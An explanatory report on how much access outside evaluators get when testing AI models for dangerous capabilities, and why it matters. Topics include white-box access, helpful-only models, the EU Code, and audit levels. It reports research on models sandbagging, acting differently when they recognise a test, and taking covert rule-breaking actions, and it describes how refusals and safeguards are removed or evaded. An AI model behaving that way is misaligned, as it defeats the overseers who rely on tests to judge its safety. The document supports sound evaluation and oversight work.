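# Access levels for AI evaluators: transparent-box access, helpful-only models, and elicitation tools developed by AI companies

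## What an outside evaluator tests, and what stands in the way

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and they let some outsiders run them too. These external evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* (2025) lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming among the subjects of outside tests on its models. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were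 both expanding this work in autumn 2026, amid doubts about the science and the field's independence.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the main kinds of test. The kind that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions, with a second model marking the answers against a rubric written by experts. In an agent test, the model carries out a multi-step task on a computer, such as finding a "flag", a piece of information hidden on a target machine. Experts may also probe the model by hand. An uplift study compares people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to move on to the slower kinds, which can take weeks, where the first results looked worrying.

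Developers base release decisions partly on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes safety frameworks in which several developers set capability thresholds in advance, and the measures each threshold triggers. In the version of OpenAI's framework that the report summarises, a "High" rating for biological or cyber capability requires security controls and safeguards, and a "Critical" rating halts further development until stricter standards are met. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or saw early warning signs that it might have, and added safeguards as a precaution. If a test misses a dangerous capability (a false negative) and the developer believes the result, the developer will release the model with weaker protection than its own framework requires.

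### The layers of a product

The model is one part of the system that the public uses. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the ChatGPT system combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Each layer of such a system can change a test score, sometimes from zero to full marks.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to open an archive on a practice computer, locked with a four-digit code, and name the first ingredient in the soup recipe inside. The recipe is harmless, but the task looks enough like password cracking that every layer matters.

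The bottom layer is the pretrained model, or base model. The developer trains it on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, from which it learns what an archive is and how to write a short program that tries codes. Without further training, though, it tends to just continue whatever text it receives. Given the archive task, it might write a second exercise in the same style, as a textbook would, and score zero.

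In the next stage, instruction training, the developer trains the model further on requests paired with good answers, and rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The model now attempts the task, and its score goes up. The same training can also lower the score if it leaves the model in the habit of explaining how to open an archive instead of opening it. Many developers also train models to write out a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. A system that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then correctly answered "coffee bean".

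Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful. A model with strong refusal training may say it cannot help when asked to get around a password, and so score zero on a task it has the skill to do.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places ahead of the user's words. If it restricts the model to questions about a shop's deliveries, the model won't open the archive, but if it explains that this is a practice machine and that several attempts are fine, the score may rise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can read the system prompt can check whether a failure came from a lack of ability or from an instruction.

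Input and output filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what goes into it and what comes out. An input filter might stop a request before it reaches the model. An output filter might withhold a correct answer, which can look to an outside evaluator as if the model failed.

The last layer is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, see the result and act again. Without tools, the model can only guess the code, and a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. With a scaffold that can run programs, the model can quickly try all 10,000 codes. A badly made scaffold can still make the model fail, for instance by cutting off the program's output just before the line with the answer.

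So the same trained model could fail this task in half a dozen ways and pass it in one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the tester drew out the performance is only a claim about a testing configuration.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

If the model names the right ingredient, that one success is enough to show that it can do the task, provided the evaluator has ruled out a few errors. The answer may have been in the training data, the grader (the person or program that marks the attempt) may have made a mistake, or the evaluator may have tuned the set-up on the same tasks used for the final score. The AI Security Institute guards against the last of these by keeping separate tasks for tuning and testing. One success does not show how often the model would succeed, or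 whether it would ever attempt such a thing unprompted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity for this reason.

A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, been blocked by a filter, lacked a tool in its scaffold, received a poorly worded request, or been unlucky on that attempt. It may even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To establish that a capability is absent, the evaluator would have to rule out all the other explanations, as well as every method that nobody has thought of yet. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about testing for flaws in general, arguing that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can find problems but cannot guarantee, with a finite number of queries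 and no further assumptions, that there are none.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. A model's capability ceiling is the best it could do with good elicitation. Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to draw out that performance, so the model scores below its ceiling. If the ceiling is above a danger threshold but the measured score is below that threshold, the result is a false negative.

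The ceiling is hard to pin down because someone can nearly always draw out a little more capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the score should represent what the model could do after about as much enhancement, by prompting, further training or extra computing time, as a motivated bad actor would carry out. This gives evaluators a target, but the paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate, so they still don't know when to stop. It also warns that an evaluator who uses more resources than any plausible attacker would is probably being too conservative.

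*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. This seems right, but the size of the margin depends on how good the elicitation was, which is itself in doubt. Gaps in testing create uncertainty, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. A model's failure at a task is decent evidence of inability if evaluators spent weeks on it with refusals removed and good tools, but almost no evidence if they spent an afternoon with the public chatbot.

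### Why an evaluator may need more than a user has

A reasonable argument for testing the finished product, including its refusals and filters, is that the public will only ever use that version. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing by inputs and outputs alone as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Some outside tests do target the finished product. In adversarial testing, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it, outsiders try to get around the safeguards with techniques that malicious actors might use. The limitation of testing only the finished product is that a model's circumstances can change after the test.

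Someone may steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The thief could then run the model on other machines without the filters or the system prompt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects studies which found that refusal training can also be removed cheaply once the weights are available.

Safeguards can also fail without any theft. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If an evaluator has tested only the product with its safeguards on, nobody outside the developer knows how much harm the model could do without them, so nobody can judge how strong they need to be.

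Evaluators also cannot make as many attempts as the public. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds in drawing out some capability. A test team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, while a million attempts by the public would produce around 100. Users are also more varied than a small team, and they keep trying after release, when better scaffolds and new prompting tricks appear. Deeper access partly makes up for this because it lets a few people remove obstacles directly instead of hoping to get past them by chance.

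### What is inside a model

Most kinds of deeper access involve numbers that users never see. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate results the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with each input.

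The network produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each token that could come next, it computes a raw score called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability. If the riddle had only three possible continuations, "coffee", "sugar" and "candle", with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities would round to 71%, 26% and 4%, and the log-probabilities to −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. An evaluator who sees only one answer will probably see "coffee", but one who sees the log-probabilities learns that the model would open with "sugar" about a quarter of the time.

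A gradient measures how much a quantity, such as the model's error on an example, would change with a small change in each of the numbers it depends on. Developers use gradients in training to decide which way to adjust the weights. An evaluator can use them to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, by training it further on extra data, often a small set.

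### The kinds of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs but can't see inside the model. Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as log-probabilities or fine-tuning through the developer's interface. White-box access, also called transparent-box access, gives the evaluator full access to the activations, gradients and logits, and sometimes the weights. Outside-the-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, covers information about the model: training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results.

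Two further items are independent of this scheme. The first is a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions but either was never trained to refuse harmful requests or has had that training undone. This differs from safeguards-off testing, in which the developer disables the filters but the model itself may still refuse. The second is the developer's scaffold, which may be far better than one an evaluator can build in the time available.

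Authors classify some kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues, who also combine access, information and time into three levels, list the helpful-only model under black-box access, presumably because the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it under outside-the-box access, together with custom fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues count as white-box. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "black-box access" alone whether the model was refusing requests during the test, which may be the most important thing to know about a dangerous-capability result.

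The developer largely decides which of these an evaluator receives. Developers have reason to be cautious, since deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. In Casper and colleagues' view, they also have strong incentives to limit access where no law requires it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that testing before release still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. One interviewee blamed short testing windows and limited access on this dependence: "you have to stay on their good side."

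## What each level of access lets an evaluator do

Labels such as "grey-box" cover several abilities that do quite different jobs. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, took them apart and sorted access to a language model into five categories:

- Sampling: sending prompts and collecting outputs, sometimes with the logits or with control over how the software picks each token.
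- Fine-tuning: using example answers, rewards (reinforcement learning) or a goal that the researcher writes as a formula, called a custom loss function.
- Inspecting: looking at the weights, activations or gradients.
- Modifying: changing the model's internal numbers while it runs. In an ablation, for example, a researcher sets part of the network to zero and watches how the output changes.
- "Meta" access: training data, documentation, checkpoints (versions saved during training) and model families, which are sets of related models that differ in size or in the fine-tuning they have had.

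A developer can grant some of these abilities without others. A researcher can ablate part of a network without seeing the values it held, and can run a small classifier on the activations without reading them directly. The developer could therefore allow a good deal of work on a model's internals while keeping those values on its own servers.

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers in April 2023 to find out what access researchers used in practice. Thirty came from five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 36 cited those papers. In 32 papers, researchers studied a model that they or their organisation had built, and in 22 they studied an openly released one. Researchers relied entirely on a developer's API, the interface through which a program sends prompts to a model, in only six papers. Five of those six were among the 15 papers on evaluation,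 and none were among the 25 on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

The count measures use, which depends on what was available as well as what was needed. APIs did not offer activations, so nobody could have done much interpretability work through them. Evaluation papers mostly relied on sampling model outputs, which could mean that sampling was enough or that evaluators wanted more access but did without it.

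In Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers, several thought that plenty of useful testing was still possible with inputs and outputs alone, although a rigorous experiment could cost more than an academic budget allowed. But seven, all of them academics, said that access had decided which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who had attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that the model had never had that training, which left the explanations without a basis, although the observed behaviour was real.

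Bucknall and Trager concluded that basic sampling, preferably after fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations at the time but might not be enough for future models. They recommended a "research API" with logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, model families, better documentation and stable versions, so that an evaluator who reruns a test later knows the model is the same.

### What log-probabilities add

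Log-probabilities are probably the easiest addition to black-box access, and they can reduce the need for repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 1,000 tries on average. An evaluator who draws 1,000 independent samples has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of seeing no such answer. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs n samples, where 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 3,000. A test with 500 such questions would take 1.5 million samples.

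With log-probabilities, the evaluator can instead write out the dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, using one query rather than 3,000. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.001. The log-probabilities are −0.69, −2.30, −2.30 and −1.61, which add up to about −6.9, and e to the power −6.9 is again about 0.001.

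This only works if the interface returns probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies. Bucknall and Trager note that an interface may instead return probabilities only for the tokens the model generated, or for the few most likely tokens at each position. A rare token may then never appear in the results.

A bigger limitation is that log-probabilities give the chance of one specified output, while evaluators usually care about a class of outputs, such as all the wordings of a dangerous answer. If the 1-in-1,000 chance is spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and an evaluator who scores only one will think the behaviour is 10,000 times rarer than it is. Adding up the chances of several wordings gives a lower bound, but there is no practical way to list them all.

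When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator has to sample many reasoning traces and average over them. In a long agent task, success also depends on how the computer responds to each action, so the evaluator still has to run the task many times and count the successes.

Log-probabilities are therefore most useful when the possible answers are few and short. Suppose a model picks the correct letter on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. Estimating that rate from 100 samples gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the model answers without reasoning first, the log-probability of the correct letter gives the 30% directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this added precision could partly make up for a short testing period.

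Control over the sampling method also lets an evaluator look for rare outputs. Many interfaces have a temperature setting, which divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so no number of samples would reveal the 1-in-1,000 answer if it starts with a less likely one. Higher temperatures make rare tokens more common. In the earlier riddle, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would raise the chance of "candle" from 4% to 12%. However, the frequencies at the higher temperature differ from those users would see.

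### Techniques that need the inside of the model

Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that black-box access was insufficient. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading private models had until then worked only with inputs, outputs and some limited documentation. Their argument relies largely on a list of techniques and the access each one requires.

An auditor who can only query a model can test it in four ways. They can run a fixed set of test questions, or have people write prompts that try to make the model misbehave. They can also use a gradient-free attack, in which a program automatically varies a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. In a transfer attack, the auditor develops a harmful prompt on a different model, whose internals are open, and then tries it on the target.

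Output probabilities give the automatic search more information. Suppose one change to a prompt raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Someone reading a few outputs would see refusals both times, but a program that reads the probabilities can detect the increase and build on that change.

With access to gradients, an evaluator can find which changes to the input are likely to raise the probability of a target output most, without trying each change in turn. Access to activations allows a latent-space attack, in which the evaluator alters the network's intermediate numbers directly instead of searching for a prompt that has the same effect. A successful latent-space attack is a warning, but it doesn't show that a user could cause the behaviour with a prompt.

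Auditors with access to a model's internals can also use mechanistic interpretability to trace a behaviour to the parts of the network that produce it. They can fine-tune the model to search for harmful capabilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Outside-the-box access lets them check the training data and the developer's methods, read source code, and design tests to fill gaps in the developer's own testing.

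Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries cannot replace deeper access. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and researchers have found such guesses unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). Through queries alone, auditors also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

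Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their list shows only which techniques each kind of access permits. Measuring how much more those techniques find requires experiments in which researchers hide a capability and see who can recover it.

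The paper also shows that developers can grant white-box access without giving away the model. Under what it calls "de facto white-box" access, auditors can indirectly run any process they like on the system, including every other technique on the list, but cannot copy its parameters. This restriction matters a good deal for the security risks of deeper access.

### Three dimensions and three access levels

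Casper and colleagues said little about how much time an auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues, writing two years later specifically about dangerous-capability tests, treat time as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model and information about it. They combine the three into Access Levels 1 to 3, which they propose as a common vocabulary.

| | AL1 | AL2: all of AL1, plus | AL3: all of AL2, plus |
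|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; switching filters on and off | Unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour of the model; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and what safety precautions it took |
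| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the developer's scaffold |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones, and about elicitation | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
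| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code, in the authors' view | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Knowing which dual-use topics the training data covered helps an evaluator guess what the model may have learned, and so where to test. Dual-use topics, such as virology, have both harmless and harmful applications. Reading the developer's transcripts can show whether a model scored poorly because it couldn't do the task or because the test didn't work.

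Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and AL2 might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. They would consider AL3 for a step change, for a release decision that depends on the evaluation, or where privacy-preserving tools can protect the developer's secrets. In their view, AL2 was clearly feasible for developers in January 2026. They wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

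The paper argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can reuse existing tests and try basic prompting, which tends to find only the obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold to suit the model, or rerun a test that broke. A longer period means the developer has to supervise the work for longer and may have to delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time and release something different from what the evaluator tested.

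The dimensions of access can partly compensate for one another. A developer that can't give evaluators more time could offer log-probabilities, so that each test needs fewer samples, or better documentation, so that evaluators need less time to understand what they're looking at. But a team with only five days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation. Some flaws, such as backdoors, are also very hard to find from a model's outputs, even when the evaluator has the full training data and knows the intended behaviour.

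The paper's definitions of the levels are not fully consistent. It describes AL1 information as "minimal", but AL1 includes details of filter design and performance that the paper's taxonomy classes as "substantial". AL2 is meant to provide substantial information, but it includes no more about training data than AL1 does, because no developer appeared to have disclosed more. The paper also says that AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, but it sets the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2.

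These mismatches arise because the levels are based partly on what developers had publicly reported doing and partly on the paper's reading of the EU Code. The paper acknowledges that the public record may not match the access companies give. The levels are useful for describing an evaluation, but the boundary between AL1 and AL2 doesn't mark a point where results become reliable.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

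The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter. Developers that sign the Code take on its commitments. Charnock and colleagues built their mapping around the word "appropriate", which in the Code can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

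According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the relevant appendices, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe to another, or if they could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must receive adequate access, and the summary's examples are activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

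The mention of versions with the fewest mitigations supports a conclusion that Charnock and colleagues reached only by inference. A measure on monitoring after release provides for access to such versions, and they argued that the same access should apply before release because the security risks and costs are similar. The chapter's definition of "model" also supports this conclusion. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no mitigations, so a developer that assessed only its public chatbot would leave out part of the model as the Code defines it.

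Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The word "most" allows for shorter tests, and evaluators have often had less time.

It is harder to say whether adequate access includes activations and gradients. The Future of Life Institute lists them as examples of adequate access, but Charnock and colleagues put them in AL3, beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research reads the same appendix as describing access for a developer's in-house evaluators, and only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore sign the Code, withhold activations from outside evaluators, and argue that it had complied.

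AL1 looks low as a minimum against the Code's standard for elicitation. As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of potential misusers. It lists fine-tuning as an example. An evaluator with AL1 access can't fine-tune, and so could hardly meet this standard alone. If the developer's own team did the fine-tuning, outsiders would be relying on the developer for the part of the test that matters most. Charnock and colleagues caution that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply.

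### Standards that begin with the conclusion

Another approach is to start with what an evaluator wants to conclude and work out what access that requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, took this approach in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

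This avoids requiring gradients for a test that doesn't need them. But someone has to judge what is enough, and AEF-1 does not say concretely when each method is necessary. That judgement can matter a lot. For example, the Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model. This makes sense if the concern is misuse by paying customers, but a thief who has stolen the weights can fine-tune them even if the developer doesn't let users do so.

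AEF-1 also covers evaluators' independence, which technical access can't provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites AEF-1's rules that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and that their payment shouldn't depend on the results.

That paper's own scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. For instance, a sound test of one model gives no evidence about a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

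An AAL-1 audit typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, see reasoning traces and logits, turn filters off, and read some internal documents, but takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. According to the paper, an AAL-1 audit cannot detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation.

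At AAL-2, auditors work for months with grey-box access, staff interviews and records of decisions. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, use model internals to look for sandbagging, and check that the model they tested is the one the public is using. They still assume the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. AAL-3 gives auditors white-box access to all models over several years and authority to examine any part of the company. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a company that uses every opportunity to cheat, and includes checks on computing hardware and unannounced inspections.

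The paper roughly estimated costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

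AL1 and AAL-1 are easy to confuse, but they measure different things and aren't equivalent. For example, the auditing paper includes logits in its lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues treat them as grey-box access. Helpful-only models are even harder to classify. An appendix to the auditing paper lists versions with few mitigations under "system access", alongside sampling and fine-tuning, which adds a third label to the black-box and outside-the-box ones already mentioned. Under Bucknall and Trager's scheme, such a version would presumably belong to a model family, and so to "meta" access.

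A reader of an evaluation learns more from a list of what the evaluator had than from an access level. Such a list covers whether the model refused requests, whether filters were on, whether fine-tuning was possible, and how many days the evaluator had access.

### Evaluation awareness and the case for activations

The arguments so far have mostly been that deeper access helps evaluators find more, or find it faster. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues instead that black-box results are losing their value because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, evaluators will see good behaviour that may not continue after release. The paper is a collaboration with AVERI, the institute where the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* works.

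This evaluation awareness is sometimes "verbalised", meaning the model remarks in its reasoning trace that the situation looks like a test. Developers have reported such remarks from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. An evaluator needs only the raw reasoning trace to find them. Apollo's case for access beyond the trace depends on further evidence that awareness changes behaviour and that some of it never appears in the trace.

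For the first, Apollo cites its own work with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers edited the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between remarks about testing and good behaviour.

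The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow, but it did not require activations or gradients. It therefore supports giving evaluators control over reasoning traces, and only indirectly supports giving them white-box access.

With access to activations, evaluators can look for evaluation awareness that a model does not verbalise. Apollo reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview verbalised evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while methods that read its activations found unverbalised awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Anthropic later used natural language autoencoders, which explain activations in words. These explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it.

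One method used on Mythos Preview was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. To build one, researchers might collect two sets of prompts, one that reads like tests and one that reads like ordinary use, and record the activations on each. The classifier learns which pattern separates the two sets, then scores new activations. In principle, it can detect a distinction that the network has computed but that never appears in the text. An evaluator who sees only outputs can't detect such a distinction, however many samples they take.

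But a probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples. If the test prompts are also tidier than the ordinary ones, the probe may respond to tidiness. Even if it responds to signs of a test, the network may represent those signs without their affecting its behaviour. Researchers can check for the first problem by trying the probe on prompts in a different style, but checking for the second requires an experiment on the network's behaviour.

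A low rate such as 6.5% is also hard to interpret without the probe's error rate. Suppose the model registers that it is in a test in 10 of 1,000 transcripts. A probe that correctly flags nine of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50, would flag 59 transcripts in total. That is a rate of 5.9%, but about 85% of the flags would be wrong. Anthropic's probes may be far more accurate than this, but readers can't tell because Apollo's article gives no error rates. The verbal explanations raise a similar doubt, since a system that describes activations in words could describe something that isn't there.

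Steering a model's activations gives stronger evidence than only reading them. Once researchers have found a pattern associated with evaluation awareness, they can suppress it while the model runs and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Because the test measures behaviour, it doesn't depend on a perfect reading of the activations. But disturbing a network can alter its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so researchers should also suppress random patterns of the same strength as a control.

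Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, but the evidence it cites shows only that awareness changed one model's covert actions considerably and two others' somewhat. The article is also mainly about loss of control, where evaluators are testing how a model chooses to behave. A model that recognises a test of biology knowledge and tries its best still gets a valid score, so awareness threatens a capability result only if it leads the model to sandbag. Apollo, whose business is testing for deception, also stands to benefit from the access it recommends.

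In tests of how a model chooses to behave, evaluators who see only its outputs seem unable to tell whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising the test. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees agreed that mature methods for reading a model's internals would be especially valuable to evaluators, but disagreed about how attainable those methods were. By 2026, Anthropic was using such methods in its own testing, which weakens the argument that they are too experimental to share.

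Apollo asks for at least raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with reduced mitigations, and intermediate activations. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. For steering, the developer could provide an interface with a switch that suppresses evaluation awareness. Outside evaluators could then run the same test with the switch on and off, without receiving the weights. But unless they could also examine the activations, they would have to take the developer's word that the switch suppressed evaluation awareness.

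## Why models that do not refuse give better capability estimates

Dangerous-capability tests involve the kinds of tasks that developers train their models to refuse. An evaluator who has only the public version of a model may see many refusals and learn very little about what the model can do. A helpful-only model attempts the same tasks without refusing, so its failures are more likely to reflect a lack of skill.

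### How developers make a helpful-only model

A developer can make a model that does not refuse by giving a pretrained model the usual instruction training without the examples and rewards that teach it to decline requests. The developer can also take a finished model that does refuse and train it further on harmful requests paired with direct answers. This second method can be quick. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis of what capability tests assume, notes that removing refusals takes very few examples because "do not refuse" is such a simple rule.

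Leaving out refusal training can be difficult. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so that no checkpoint exists from just before the refusals appeared. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper by Dillon Bowen and three colleagues at FAR.AI, concludes that the developer must then build a helpful-only version specifically for testing.

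Leading companies already use helpful-only models widely in their own safety work, according to *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025). For example, if a released model's harmful outputs resemble those of its helpful-only version, its safety training has probably failed somewhere. Outside researchers could not get these models, so Zhao and Dong made their own from open-weight models.

A pretrained base model hasn't been trained to refuse either, but it is a poor substitute for a helpful-only model. It also hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it would fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to refusal.

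### Why turning off the filters is not enough

Turning off a model's system-level safeguards can make little difference to testing if the model is still trained to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its models responded to requests tied to advanced cybersecurity work, such as getting past a login system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them, and to 2% without its system-level cyber filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to vetted defenders, responded to 95%.

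GPT-5.6-Cyber is an imperfect example of a helpful-only model, though. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI built it on Sol and trained it both to refuse fewer cyber requests and to be better at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The extra skill probably has little effect on the 95% figure, which is how often the model responds, not how often it succeeds. But an evaluator who compared how many tasks Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber solved couldn't tell how much of the difference came from fewer refusals and how much from the extra skill.

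OpenAI also gave some outside evaluators a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. A footnote in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, treats "railfree" as another name for helpful-only, meaning that the filters are off and the model shows no learned refusal behaviour. This definition doesn't cover how OpenAI made the version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, uses the term when summarising SecureBio's tests without defining it. METR lists the railfree version among the things it received but doesn't define the term or give the version a separate score.

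Developers have also used vaguer labels. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without stating how often they still refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests. Readers would learn more from a measured refusal rate on each test than from any of these labels.

### What refusals do to a score

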